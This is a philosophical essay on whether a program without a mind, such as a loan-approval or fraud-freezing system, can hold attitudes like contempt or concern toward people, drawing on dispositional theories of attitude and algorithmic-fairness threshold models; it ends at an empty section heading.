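# Attitudes as dispositions: can an agent without a mind hold an attitude toward someone?

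## What it means to hold an attitude toward someone

An attitude toward someone is a stance whose object is a person or a group of people. The usual examples are respect, contempt, trust, care and indifference. Philosophers disagree about whether such a stance is a feeling, a judgement, a way of treating people, or some mixture of these. Everyday words do little to settle this, and Brudholm (2019), in *Hatred as an Attitude*, finds it unclear even whether hatred is an emotion, an attitude, a sentiment or a passion. The disagreement bears on whether something without a mind, such as a computer program that makes decisions about people, could hold an attitude toward them.

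In a hypothetical loan office, a clerk despises the people of one poor district. When Ann, who lives there, applies for a loan, he turns her away out of contempt. A year later the lender replaces him with a program that estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. The program gives heavy weight to the address, and it rejects Ann along with everyone else the clerk would have refused. Nobody who built or bought the program had anything against the district, so it has no human contempt to pass on. The clerk plainly held an attitude toward Ann, but did the program hold one too?

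Whether contempt requires feelings or intentions is the point in dispute, so we can't rule out contempt in a program just because it feels nothing and has no intention to harm. Refusing the same people as the clerk doesn't show that the program has contempt either, because a clerk who followed a lending rule he hated would also have refused them, with no contempt for anyone.

### Contempt for Ann and beliefs about Ann

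In philosophy, "attitude" more often refers to propositional attitudes, which are stances toward a claim or a state of affairs, such as believing that the earth moves or hoping that it will rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts most of them into two groups. One includes beliefs, which have to match the world and are false if they don't, and the other includes desires, which are satisfied when the world comes to match them. Contempt for Ann doesn't obviously belong in either group, because it is neither true nor false and it is hard to say what event would satisfy it.

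In *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional*, Grzankowski argues against propositionalism, the claim that all attitudes come down to propositional ones. On that view, an attitude toward a woman might consist of beliefs and desires about her, such as that she is lazy, that she won't repay, and that she should go away. But liking Sally is different from liking that Sally is pretty, because the second is liking a fact about her, and one can like a fact about someone without liking them. Obama liked that Osama bin Laden was dead, for example, without liking bin Laden. Adding more propositional attitudes doesn't obviously solve the problem, since Jim can believe that Jackie is kind, hope that she finds a good job and like that she helps the needy, and still be unable to stand her.

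A propositionalist can fall back on a weaker claim, that two people never differ in whom or what they like, fear or hate unless they also differ in some propositional attitude. Grzankowski answers with a thought experiment modelled on a real experiment with birds. Smith took six young great kiskadees from their covered nests just after their eyes opened, raised them in captivity and showed them painted dowels. The birds gave intense alarm calls at dowels banded like a venomous coral snake, but not at the others. In the thought experiment, Adam's ancestors evolved among deadly snakes and Barry's did not. The two men have led identical lives, neither has ever met a snake, and both sincerely say that snakes aren't dangerous and that they would like to see one. When each man's twin brother meets a snake, Adam's brother panics and Barry's does not. So it seems that Adam fears snakes even while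 sitting quietly in his room, and that Barry doesn't fear them, though all the evidence suggests that the two believe and want the same things.

Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, replies that naming the object of an attitude explains too little. Jenny and Charles both desire Johnny Depp, but Charles is a cannibal. They want different things, and we can't predict what either will do without knowing what each wants to do with Depp. Similarly, Adam, who is afraid of snakes, would become more frightened if a snake came nearer, but not if it coiled itself into the second letter of his name, so what he fears is being near snakes. Sinhababu suggests that even love may be a rich collection of propositional attitudes, including a desire that the beloved be happy, but grants that settling this requires a fuller account of love.

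The dispute continues. Grzankowski (2016), in *Limits of propositionalism*, still thinks the case against propositionalism succeeds, but he takes Sinhababu's worries seriously and tries to sharpen them. Guillemette, in *Non-Propositional Attitudes Supervene on Disjunctive Propositional Attitude Complexes*, accepts that love and hate are real mental states but denies that they are independent of propositional ones. The essay *Belief-that and Belief-in* explores Franz Brentano's reduction in the opposite direction, which paraphrases every report of believing that something is so as a report of believing in something.

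Sinhababu seems right about prediction, and his point also applies to contempt. We can know that a man despises Ann without knowing whether he will insult her, avoid her or talk over her head. But it doesn't follow that the missing details are beliefs and desires. Before any snake turns up, the plainest difference between Adam and Barry is how each would react to one.

If contempt for Ann is just a set of beliefs and desires, then a loan program that has neither cannot despise her. That argument fails if contempt is a stance in its own right, though other arguments remain, and Grzankowski himself counts liking and hating as mental states. Someone who takes beliefs and desires to be dispositions as well will also have to ask whether a program without a mind can have them.

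### Dispositions

A disposition is a property of being such that one would act or react in a given way under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Fragility is the stock example. A glass that stands in a cupboard for fifty years and never breaks was fragile the whole time, because it would have broken if someone had struck it. As a rough formula:

x is disposed to do R in conditions C if and only if x would do R if C came about.

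The clerk and the program are both disposed to refuse a loan (R) when someone from the district applies (C). They have this disposition even on a Sunday when nobody applies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives examples that show why the formula needs repair. A glass inside packing material won't break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as it was on the shelf. A dead wire would conduct electricity if touched by a conductor, provided it had a device attached that made it live just before contact. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck within earshot of a man who hates the sound so much that he tears the dish apart.

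Each case has a human counterpart. A clerk may despise Ann but treat her politely because his manager is standing behind him. A second clerk has nothing against anyone, but a colleague is waiting to slander Ann to him as soon as she walks in, so he would treat her with contempt if she came, although he does not despise her now. A third clerk would refuse her only because a voice in his earpiece ordered him to.

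The usual repair is to add "other things being equal" to the claim that x would do R in C. People use such clauses easily without being able to list every exception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A man who wants rain, and believes it will rain only if he washes his car, will wash his car unless it starts raining first, the neighbour's loose dog frightens him, or he has a seizure.

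Philosophers disagree about how to spell out the clause. Sungho Choi holds that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. By the same reasoning, the supervised clerk is not disposed to insult Ann, only to insult her when nobody is watching, and his contempt would have to consist in that narrower disposition. On David Lewis's account, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property which, if it lasted long enough, would join with the blow to cause the breaking. This deals with the wire case, though critics say it doesn't deal with the packing. It also requires an intrinsic property that would help cause the behaviour, which a bare "would do R in C" leaves out.

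Contempt usually involves several dispositions. The clerk would also doubt Ann's word, laugh at her shoes, and be slow to help if she fainted at the counter. The program, as described, would only refuse her loan. So although the two did the same thing, they differ in much of what they would do in other situations, and we can identify that difference without considering whether either has a mind.

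### Four reasons for saying no

People who deny that the program could despise Ann may give several reasons at once: it doesn't really do anything, it doesn't intend anything, it has no idea who she is, and it feels nothing. These are separate claims, about acting, intending, intentionality and sentience respectively.

In a thin sense, a system acts when it selects one course over others in pursuit of a goal. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers also require an intention, which distinguishes actions from things that happen to a person, such as tripping, sneezing and blinking.

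An intention is a commitment to a course of action. Philosophers disagree about what that commitment is. Some think it is a kind of desire, others a kind of belief, and Michael Bratman treated it as something like a plan that controls behaviour. Elizabeth Anscombe denied that intention is a mental state at all, with the odd result that a person who intends to visit Cairo in four years has already begun to do so. Whatever the right account, contempt is not itself an intention, because the clerk can despise Ann for years without intending to do anything to her.

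Intentionality is the property of being about something. It differs from intention, because beliefs and fears have it too. The clerk's belief that Ann lives in the district is about Ann, but it doesn't commit him to doing anything. It is a further question whether the score the program computes from her form is about her in the same sense.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It seems that a state can be about something even at moments when it involves no such experience. For example, a person can believe for decades that a descendant of Hegel was born in Louisville, Kentucky, and hardly ever think about it. Conversely, some philosophers think that moods and bodily sensations are felt but are not about anything.

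A non-mental agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of goals and, by assumption, has no mind in the ordinary sense. The loan program is one. It acts in the thin sense, but it doesn't mean to harm Ann, understand who she is or feel anything about her. The assumption leaves open whether the program's internal states are about anything in some thinner sense, whether its dispositions are rich or stable enough to be worth calling an attitude, and which existing systems are non-mental agents. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) describe self-driving cars, healthcare robots and autonomous weapons as a new kind of agent, because they learn things that nobody programmed into them and make decisions "at least in some sense of the word". But their argument relies on an account of good and ill will in terms of desire, so they would not take every such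 system to be non-mental in the full sense.

Most philosophers class attitudes as mental. If "mental" is part of what the word "attitude" means, then an agent without a mind has no attitudes by definition, and there is nothing left to discuss. A more useful question is whether contempt requires the particular things that an agent without a mind is assumed to lack.

### The will behind the act

Ann has no loan either way, so why should she care whether anyone despised her? The classic answer comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture on free will to the British Academy. Strawson started from what he called a commonplace, that people care very much about others' attitudes and intentions toward them, and not only about what others do to them. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate this with two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it because someone pushed her,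 and Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts just as much in both cases, but you will probably think Babila is cruel and not think the same of Abegail.

Likewise, a benefit calls for gratitude when someone meant it for you, but not when it was a side effect of some other plan. Strawson added that in some cases, such as deliberate rudeness or studied indifference, the attitude is most or all of the injury.

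Babila's act expresses what later writers call her quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference toward others that an action shows. Reactive attitudes are responses to quality of will, such as resentment, gratitude and, when the will is one's own, guilt. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, adds that how much good will people may expect depends on the relationship; a spouse who steps on your toe on a crowded bus is in a different position from a stranger who does. The question about the loan program concerns quality of will. It is separate from whether Ann could fittingly resent the program and from whether the program's lack of contempt would make her treatment any less wrong, on which theories of discrimination disagree.

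Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that can soften resentment. "He was pushed" changes how we see the injury, because it tells us that an ordinary, responsible person showed no ill will on this occasion. "He's only a child" changes how we see the agent, and invites what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we think about managing, treating or training someone rather than quarrelling with them. "It's only a program" sounds like a plea of this second kind. If it is a good plea, the program has no will, so its refusal showed Ann no ill will.

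Indifference makes this harder to judge. Strawson listed it with contempt and malevolence among the attitudes that bother people. The program has no concern for Ann, but neither does the counter she leans on, and nobody resents a counter for its indifference. The kind of indifference that hurts either requires a capacity for regard that the agent fails to use, or requires only treating people in a way that gives their interests no weight. Strawson didn't need to choose between these because he was discussing human beings, who have the capacity and can also behave in that way.

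### Four views

Four views give different answers about the program. Their names here are working labels and not established terms.

- On the weak view, holding an attitude toward someone is nothing more than being disposed to act toward them in certain ways.
- On the broad dispositional view, which extends Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief, an attitude is a pattern of dispositions to feel and think as well as to act.
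- On the functional view, an attitude is an internal state defined by its role in guiding behaviour, whether or not anyone feels it.
- On the strong view, an attitude toward someone requires real understanding, feeling or recognition of the other as a person.

The clerk despises Ann on all of these views. On the strong view, the program cannot despise her if it really is a non-mental agent. On the weak view, it could if it had a wide enough range of dispositions toward the people of the district, but a program that only refuses loans may well lack that range. On the functional view, the answer depends on how the program arrives at its refusals. The broad dispositional view is the hardest to apply, because a program might match only the part of the pattern that concerns action, and it is not obvious how much of the pattern is enough.

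## The weak view: an attitude is a tendency to treat someone in certain ways

On the weak view, the clerk's contempt for Ann consists in how he is disposed to treat her, and in nothing else. As a definition:

S holds attitude A toward P if and only if S is disposed, across a suitable range of circumstances, to treat P in the ways characteristic of A.

Treating someone in a certain way means acting toward them, at least in the thin sense, and a counter doesn't act. So the counter Ann leans on can't be indifferent to her. Critics think the definition is still far too broad.

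To say which ways of treating people are characteristic of contempt, a defender of the weak view can borrow an idea from Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). Schwitzgebel defines the stereotype of an attitude as the cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic of someone who has it. People can produce such a cluster on the spot, even for an attitude they have never considered. His example is a nerdish love of squids, which would involve prominently displayed pictures of squids, an interest in squid news and passionate feelings about how squids compare with octopuses. The weak view keeps the behavior in a stereotype, such as displaying the pictures, and leaves out the feelings.

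The "suitable range" is vague, and probably has to be, since nobody can list every exception to a disposition. But it must include more than one kind of situation, so the original loan program doesn't qualify.

Suppose the lender expands the program so that it also answers the phone, books appointments and handles complaints, with the goal of keeping costs down. It has learned that people from Ann's district rarely take their business elsewhere, so it leaves them on hold longest, asks them for papers that nobody else has to send, and closes their complaints unread. Better repayment records would not change any of this. On the weak view, the program could plausibly count as having contempt for them, or at least as being indifferent to them.

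### Why conduct might be enough

Ann can't observe the clerk's thoughts. She learns that he despises her from what he does and how he talks, and even a confession would be conduct. If we only ever attribute contempt on the basis of conduct, we might conclude that contempt is a pattern of conduct.

That conclusion doesn't follow, since doctors learn of infections from fevers and an infection is not a fever. Schwitzgebel distinguishes between superficial and deep accounts. A superficial account of being a cat identifies it with a cluster of observable features, such as having fur and chasing small animals. A deep account identifies it with something that explains those features, such as DNA or ancestry. A perfect duplicate of a cat that formed by chance out of disordered matter would be a cat on the superficial account, but not on a deep account that requires the right ancestors. We recognise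 cats by their fur on either account, so the way we recognise them can't show which account is correct, and the same is true of contempt.

A defender can also argue that conduct is what affects people. Ann loses the loan and an hour on hold, whatever mental states, if any, lie behind the decision. Strawson's commonplace seems to count against this, because people mind the ill will as well as the injury. The weak view can explain much of that, though I doubt it can explain all of it. When you learn that Babila trod on your foot to hurt you, you learn that she would do it again, would do worse if she could, and wouldn't help if you fell. Abegail, who was pushed, has none of these dispositions.

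If a daughter learns from an old letter that her late father despised her, she will mind, even though he can no longer do anything to her.

The best argument for the weak view starts from the fact that people can be wrong about their own attitudes. They can sincerely believe that they respect a group and still talk over its members, doubt their word and pass them over for jobs. Schwitzgebel describes a man who believes he is God's gift to women. He may never say so, even to himself, but he expects his advances to succeed, and when they fail he finds an excuse or quickly forgets. In cases like these we usually trust people's conduct over what they say about themselves. This shows that someone can hold an attitude without knowing it, but not that the attitude is the conduct, because people could be just as wrong about a hidden mental state.

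The argument also works better for some attitudes, such as respect, than for others, such as dislike. A manager who feels warmly toward his staff but reads their private mail and ignores everything they say doesn't respect them, and his warm feelings hardly seem to matter. But a nurse may be unable to stand a patient and still treat him impeccably for years. A defender of the weak view must either find some disposition that her sense of duty is masking, such as a readiness to swap shifts to avoid him, or deny that she dislikes him.

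### Where the view comes from

None of the main sources of the weak view contains it in pure form. The oldest is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacked the picture of the mind as a hidden place where private events cause what the body does. For Ryle, calling a man vain means that he tends to talk about himself, seek out important people and brush off criticism, not that he feels vain before each boast. The vain man is often the last to notice his vanity. But Ryle also counted the man's daydreams about his own success as part of his vanity, and daydreaming is not a way of treating anyone.

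Schwitzgebel notes that Ryle insisted on different kinds of dispositions, including tendencies, capacities, liabilities and pronenesses. A husband can have the capacity to smooth over quarrels without any tendency to do it, and a vase can be liable to break without being prone to. Almost anyone is liable to treat Ann badly under enough pressure, so a liability can't be enough for contempt. The weak view needs something closer to a tendency. Schwitzgebel suggests that love might even require tendencies that actually show themselves.

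Psychologists mostly use the word differently. According to *Implicit?*, a review of research on implicit attitudes, "attitude" typically refers to a latent mental construct that researchers assume underlies people's evaluative responses. Edouard Machery rejects this picture in *What is an Attitude?*, a summary of his chapter "De-Freuding Implicit Attitudes". He argues that attitudes are broad dispositions to behave and think in ways that express a positive or negative valence, which makes them traits, like honesty. On his view, they depend on a "psychological basis" of beliefs, emotions, associations and self-control, but are not identical with any of it.

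If Machery is right, psychologists should stop dividing attitudes into explicit ones, which people can report, and implicit ones, which they can't. When a man sincerely thinks he is brave and then runs away, we say he is a coward who is wrong about himself, not that he has explicit courage and implicit cowardice. Machery claims that his view also explains why indirect measures of bias, such as the implicit association test, predict behaviour poorly, and why they do no better where asking people predicts badly, as in race relations. On his view, each measure picks up only one or a few of the mental states that the trait depends on. But the tests would also predict poorly if attitudes were mental states that the tests measured badly, so the result supports the trait view only modestly.

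The distinction between a trait and its basis is useful to the weak view. Glass and porcelain are both fragile, though their inner structures differ. If contempt is a trait, then perhaps it too could have different bases, such as beliefs and emotions in the clerk and learned weights in the program. Machery doesn't draw that conclusion, and his traits include dispositions to think, which the weak view would have to leave out.

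The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further in removing the mind, though their subject was moral agency and not attitudes. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they defended a "mind-less morality", in which something can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. Whether a system is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features that we choose to describe it by. At a given level, an agent has to be:

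- interactive, so that it changes state in response to a stimulus;
- autonomous, so that it can also change state without one;
- adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The expanded loan program could meet all these conditions. It responds to calls, updates its records overnight, and revises its own weights based on who complains. An older version with frozen weights would fail the last one. Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on what we can observe. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

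This gives the weak view a precedent for judging a system by what it does at a stated level of description. It doesn't supply an account of contempt, because a single bad action can cross a moral threshold without coming from a standing disposition. For example, a program that wrongly refuses one applicant because of a misprint has no standing disposition toward her. The account of agency is also contested. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, for instance, criticises how the account uses interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

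The closest precedent comes from design research. In *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2022) propose treating respect as something that agents enact. Designers can then discuss whether a device behaves respectfully without first deciding whether it has a person's moral capacities. They think voice assistants already "perform" enough social functioning for people to see them as respectful or disrespectful. A program that forces a tutorial on all new users, for example, treats every one of them as unable to work it out alone. A smart thermostat that stops an old man from setting his heating dangerously low looks after his needs but overrides his choice, so it may be respectful in one sense and disrespectful in another.

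Seymour and colleagues talk this way for a practical reason, but that doesn't make it a theory of what respect is. Being seen as respectful also differs from being respectful. It is often unclear, too, whose respect is in question. Seymour and colleagues discuss Langdon Winner's account of Robert Moses's road bridges, which were too low for buses and so kept out people who couldn't afford cars. They suggest asking whether the bridge and the systems that created it together perform racism toward a group, instead of asking whether the bridge is racist. The weak view needs a more definite answer about who holds the attitude, because its definition has a place for only one S.

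They also raise a difficulty about P. A classifier always gives the same result for two people with the same recorded characteristics, however different their lives are. The loan program's disposition therefore applies to anyone with a certain address, and Ann would escape it by moving across town, whereas the clerk might well go on despising her. So the program's attitude, if it has one, is toward the people of the district, and toward Ann only as one of them. This doesn't rule out its being an attitude, since much human contempt is for groups, but it is less specifically about Ann than the clerk's is.

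### With a minimal mind, or with none

The definition leaves open whether an attitude is something mental, and this gives the weak view two quite different readings.

On the first reading, attitudes are mental states or mental traits, as most philosophers assume, and having the right dispositions is all it takes to have one. It follows that anything with the dispositions has at least a minimal mind. Schwitzgebel shows the appeal of this view with a story about aliens from Beta Hydri who seem to value molybdenum over gold. They trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum without hesitating, list molybdenum at a higher price, and praise each other for making such trades. We know nothing about their biology or how their minds are organised, yet it seems natural to say that they value molybdenum more. But Schwitzgebel also gives his aliens conscious experiences, including a pleasant swelling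 in the shoulders when a trade succeeds. A defender of the weak view has to claim that the aliens would still value molybdenum more without the swelling, and the story doesn't support that claim.

On the second reading, "attitude" names a pattern of treatment, which needs no mind. The word's history slightly supports this reading. Schwitzgebel points out that "attitude" once meant posture, especially in statues and paintings, and gained its psychological use only in the 19th century. A statue can have a defiant posture without defying anyone. But an old meaning can't settle what the word means now, and Schwitzgebel himself calls an attitude a posture of the mind.

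Only the second reading allows a non-mental agent to hold an attitude. On the first reading, if the expanded program has the dispositions that make up contempt for Ann, then it has a mind of some kind, and we were wrong to class it as a non-mental agent.

Someone might reply that a "minimal mind" is not a mind in the ordinary sense, so the program could have one and still count as a non-mental agent. Then the two readings give the same account of what the program does and would do, and differ only in whether they use the word "mind". That word can still mislead, because people who hear that a program has a mind tend to expect that it can also suffer or understand what it is doing, and the dispositions in the definition don't guarantee either.

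The second reading has the opposite problem, because it can seem to change the subject. Nobody denied that programs treat people in regular ways, and calling that regularity "contempt" adds nothing unless the word keeps some of its usual uses. For instance, it should help us predict how Ann will be treated in new situations and distinguish the contemptuous clerk from the one who refused her but hated the rule. For at least one attitude, concern for people, there is a proposal precise enough to test.

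### Reading concern off a decision rule

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people from one group relative to another, not on the outcomes each group gets. They draw on Strawson's demand for goodwill and on the economist Gary Becker, who modelled a prejudiced employer as someone who acts as if hiring from a certain group carried an extra cost. They place the decision-maker's concern in its utility function, which represents how good or bad it takes each outcome to be. Differences in concern then appear as differences in how sure it must be before acting against someone.

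The link between costs and thresholds is ordinary decision theory. Suppose the lender's bank also runs a program that freezes accounts it flags for possible fraud. Let p be the probability that a given customer is committing fraud. Freezing an honest customer's account is a false positive, with cost c_FP, and leaving a fraudster's account open is a false negative, with cost c_FN. Suppose also, for simplicity, that correct decisions cost nothing.

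If the program freezes the account, it makes a mistake only if she is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the account open, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Freezing is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and so the rule is to freeze the account if

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose the program treats a false positive as nine times as bad as a false negative for customers in Beth's district, but only three times as bad in Ann's. The threshold for freezing an account is then 9/10, or 0.90, for Beth and 3/4, or 0.75, for Ann. Suppose also that the probability of fraud is 0.80 for each woman. If the loss from a false negative is set at 1, freezing Beth's account has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.8 for leaving it open, so the program leaves it open. Freezing Ann's has an expected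 loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against the same 0.8, so the program freezes her account, even though the evidence against the two women is equally strong.

We can also calculate the ratio of the costs from the threshold. If the threshold is t, the ratio is t / (1 − t), so someone who observed only the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.75 could work out the ratios of 9:1 and 3:1. The calculation doesn't refer to any feeling or intention. On the second reading of the weak view, a program that consistently requires less evidence before acting against Ann's district thereby shows the people there less concern, provided the costs represent what happens to them.

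The original loan program, by contrast, applied one threshold to everyone and refused people from the district because their address raised their estimated risk. By this test, it showed the district no less concern than anyone else. But comparing the groups' thresholds doesn't measure how much weight anybody's interests get, so the program could show everyone equally little concern.

### What a threshold leaves open

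A threshold fixes only the ratio of the two costs. Different pairs of costs give the same threshold:

| Cost of freezing an honest customer's account | Cost of missing a fraud | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

If Beth's costs are 9 and 1, then Ann's could be 3 and 1, and the program treats a wrongful freeze as a third as bad when it happens to someone like Ann. But Ann's costs could also be 9 and 3. Then a wrongful freeze counts just as much for Ann as for Beth, but a missed fraud counts for more in Ann's district, perhaps because fraudsters there prey on elderly neighbours who never get their money back. The lower threshold would then come from greater concern for people in the district, even though it is worse for Ann.

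The costs may not be Ann's. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, complains that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit, and not those of disadvantaged groups. A bank might set a high threshold for freezing Beth's account because rich customers leave when it freezes theirs. That would protect Beth only as a source of fees, and the protection would disappear if all her neighbours were locked into long contracts.

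The threshold also doesn't show whether the program learned it, an engineer typed it in, or a regulator imposed it on the bank. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) treat fairness as a constraint on a decision-maker that otherwise maximises some utility, and such constraints can lead to different thresholds for different groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, had already analysed pretrial release decisions in this way. Suppose a rule requires the bank to freeze the same share of accounts in every district. If fraud scores run higher in Ann's district, the bank has to use a higher threshold there to comply. Although the bank is only obeying the rule, someone who used that threshold to infer how much weight it gives each kind of mistake would conclude that it has a special concern for Ann's neighbours.

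Bad data can also produce a gap. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) models a firm that gains the same amount from each qualified person it accepts and loses the same amount from each unqualified one, whichever of two groups they belong to. Errors in the data about one group can raise the score its members need without changing the score the other group needs, and the firm earns less as a result. These thresholds apply to a measured score, not to the true probability that a person is qualified, but an outsider will often see only the score.

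Concern can also affect how confident you become, before any threshold is applied. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (2019), Babic and Johnson King imagine that your new neighbour, Mary, is about to start work at the local university. You have just read a reliable study in which 70% of the women working at such universities were administrative assistants and 30% were faculty. They argue that rationality doesn't require you to think Mary is 70% likely to be an assistant, because how much you mind a particular mistake may properly affect your confidence. In their model, a person's starting opinion works like a set of imaginary earlier observations, to which she adds the real ones.

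Suppose two fraud officers each examine ten accounts from Ann's district and find fraud in eight. The first starts with the equivalent of one fraudulent and one honest account, and so puts the probability that the next account is fraudulent at 9/12, or 0.75. The second is more reluctant to think ill of people there. She starts with the equivalent of two fraudulent accounts and ten honest ones, and arrives at 10/22, or about 0.45. If both use a threshold of 0.60, the first officer freezes the next account and the second doesn't, so the difference in their concern lies entirely in their probabilities.

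Even the whole pattern of someone's decisions may leave their attitude unclear. In *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) consider cases where a mistake in either direction would be morally terrible, such as believing a student's false report that a classmate assaulted her or disbelieving a true one. In their model, people who are maximally unsure how to weigh these two mistakes often act like people who are indifferent to both. A conscientious person and a callous one could then handle the same report in the same way.

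A defender of the weak view can answer some of this by looking at more dispositions. The conscientious person would change her conduct if someone convinced her that one of the harms was greater, and the callous person would not. Similarly, we could make a wrongful freeze worse for Ann, say by making her rent due the next morning, while keeping the probability of fraud and the bank's profits the same. If the program then required more evidence before freezing her account, her interests would be affecting how it treats her. If no such change ever made it require more evidence, it would be indifferent to her on the weak view, however high its threshold was.

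Facts about who chose the threshold are harder to recover in this way, because they concern the past. A defender can say that they don't affect whether there is an attitude, since people who learned their contempt from their parents still have it. But the clerk with the voice in his earpiece refused Ann only because someone else told him to, and his refusals didn't seem to express any contempt of his own. A program that reads its thresholds from a file the bank rewrites every morning is much like that clerk. A program that has learned its thresholds, and would keep applying them after everyone at the bank had forgotten them, is a better candidate for having an attitude of its own.

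## The broad dispositional view: feelings and thoughts are part of the pattern

In Schwitzgebel's own account, a stereotype includes the feelings and thoughts that the weak view leaves out. For him, a clerk who despises Ann is disposed to turn her away, to enjoy doing so a little, to be annoyed when a colleague praises her, and to assume she is lying before she has finished her sentence. These feelings and thoughts are as much a part of the clerk's contempt as turning her away.

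Schwitzgebel means the account to cover every kind of attitude, including believing that snow is white, forgiving an insult, loving Tim and trusting Elena. It has two clauses, which we can combine roughly as follows:

An agent has an attitude if and only if the agent's dispositions match the stereotype for that attitude, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, and the agent meets any further conditions the attitude requires.

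The first clause is the main part of the account. Schwitzgebel adds the second partly as a concession, because some attitudes seem to depend on more than dispositions. Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is, and perhaps nobody can have marital love for a spouse who has died. He thinks dispositions may explain more of these cases than we expect. A widow may be disposed to try to make plans with her husband, but she can't be disposed to make plans with him. The second clause seems to matter little for contempt, since the clerk could go on despising Ann after her death.

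Someone who values her marriage is disposed to behave in certain ways, such as spending time working through quarrels. She is also disposed to feel alarm if her husband seems to be losing interest. Schwitzgebel calls this a phenomenal disposition, meaning a disposition to have a certain conscious experience. She also has cognitive dispositions, which are dispositions to enter other mental states, such as concluding that a job abroad isn't worth the strain.

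*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) sets out the account for beliefs. Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of the stereotype a person matches, and the more central the parts she matches, the more apt it is to say she has the belief. Some failures to match don't count against her. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may not admit to a thirsty guest that there is any in the fridge, but we don't conclude that he has forgotten it. He still has the rest of the pattern, and he will show it once the guest has gone. The clerk who is polite to Ann only while his manager is watching has a similar excuse. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate excused failures from real ones, and he relies on people's practised sense of the difference.

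### Why feelings count as much as conduct

Schwitzgebel's account of attitudes is superficial in the same sense as classifying cats by their fur. But the surface includes much that nobody else can see, such as silent thoughts and pangs of envy. It excludes only brain states and the low-level organisation of the mind.

Superficial accounts differ over which dispositions make up an attitude. On behaviourist accounts, which the weak view resembles, they are dispositions to outward behaviour. On intellectualist accounts, they are dispositions to sincerely say or endorse certain things, so a clerk who sincerely professed respect for everyone would respect Ann however he treated her. Liberal accounts, including Schwitzgebel's own, give equal weight to behaviour, feelings and thoughts. Schwitzgebel objects to intellectualism partly on moral grounds, because it lets people take credit for the attitudes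 they would like to have. For example, a man who treats women as stupid could tell himself that he is an egalitarian at heart.

His argument against behaviourism starts from the fact that we want to know what other people think and feel, as well as how they will act. *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025) gives the example of a friend who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. You want to know whether she would like a pair for her birthday, but also what she is quietly thinking about your new boyfriend, who wears them. Suppose she reacted outwardly as expected, but the sight of plaid secretly delighted her, or made her experience only the sound of a trumpet. Most people would then hesitate to say that she found the dungarees hideous.

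These variations show that the wrong feelings can spoil a match, but not that a match requires any feelings. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about a being that behaved just as we do and experienced nothing. The argument from what we want to know is more persuasive, and it seems to apply better to attitudes toward people than to opinions about trousers. If a nurse treats a patient impeccably but can't stand him, his care doesn't suffer. But if he found out how she felt, he would probably say he had been wrong about her attitude toward him.

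### The right profile with unknown insides

Andi's case is the counterpart to that of the BetaHydrians, the aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. A future brain scanner finds a sentence stored in her head that translates as "giraffes are born six feet tall". Yet if you ask her, she says they are probably born no more than three feet tall, and she is surprised if a zookeeper tells her the truth. Nothing is interfering with her answers. Andi has the inner state that some deep account of belief requires but none of the usual dispositions, and it seems wrong to say that she believes giraffes are born six feet tall.

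The BetaHydrians, by contrast, act, think and feel as creatures who value molybdenum over gold would, but nobody knows what is inside them. Schwitzgebel suggests that they could be made of solid balsa wood, if we can imagine balsa wood supporting such a pattern, and we would still say they value molybdenum more. He adds that because we use words like "value" and "resent" to praise, blame and predict, we should apply them according to the features we care about when we do those things.

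The case of Andi is too easy for Schwitzgebel, because few defenders of a deep account think that a stored sentence is enough for belief regardless of its effects. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) defend a theory on which beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and which relations count depends on generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. A sentence that never affected anything Andi said or expected would be an odd candidate for a belief on that theory too. Schwitzgebel sees this difficulty and proposes that we find the largest gap that a given deep account allows between the inner state and the dispositions, then ask which of the two we would rather go by. He bets that we will usually choose the dispositions, but the two cases alone don't establish that.

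The BetaHydrians do show that the broad view doesn't exclude agents for being made of unfamiliar materials. If a loan program had the full profile of contempt, including the feelings, it would despise Ann even though it ran on silicon.

### Alfred, Juliet and "kind of"

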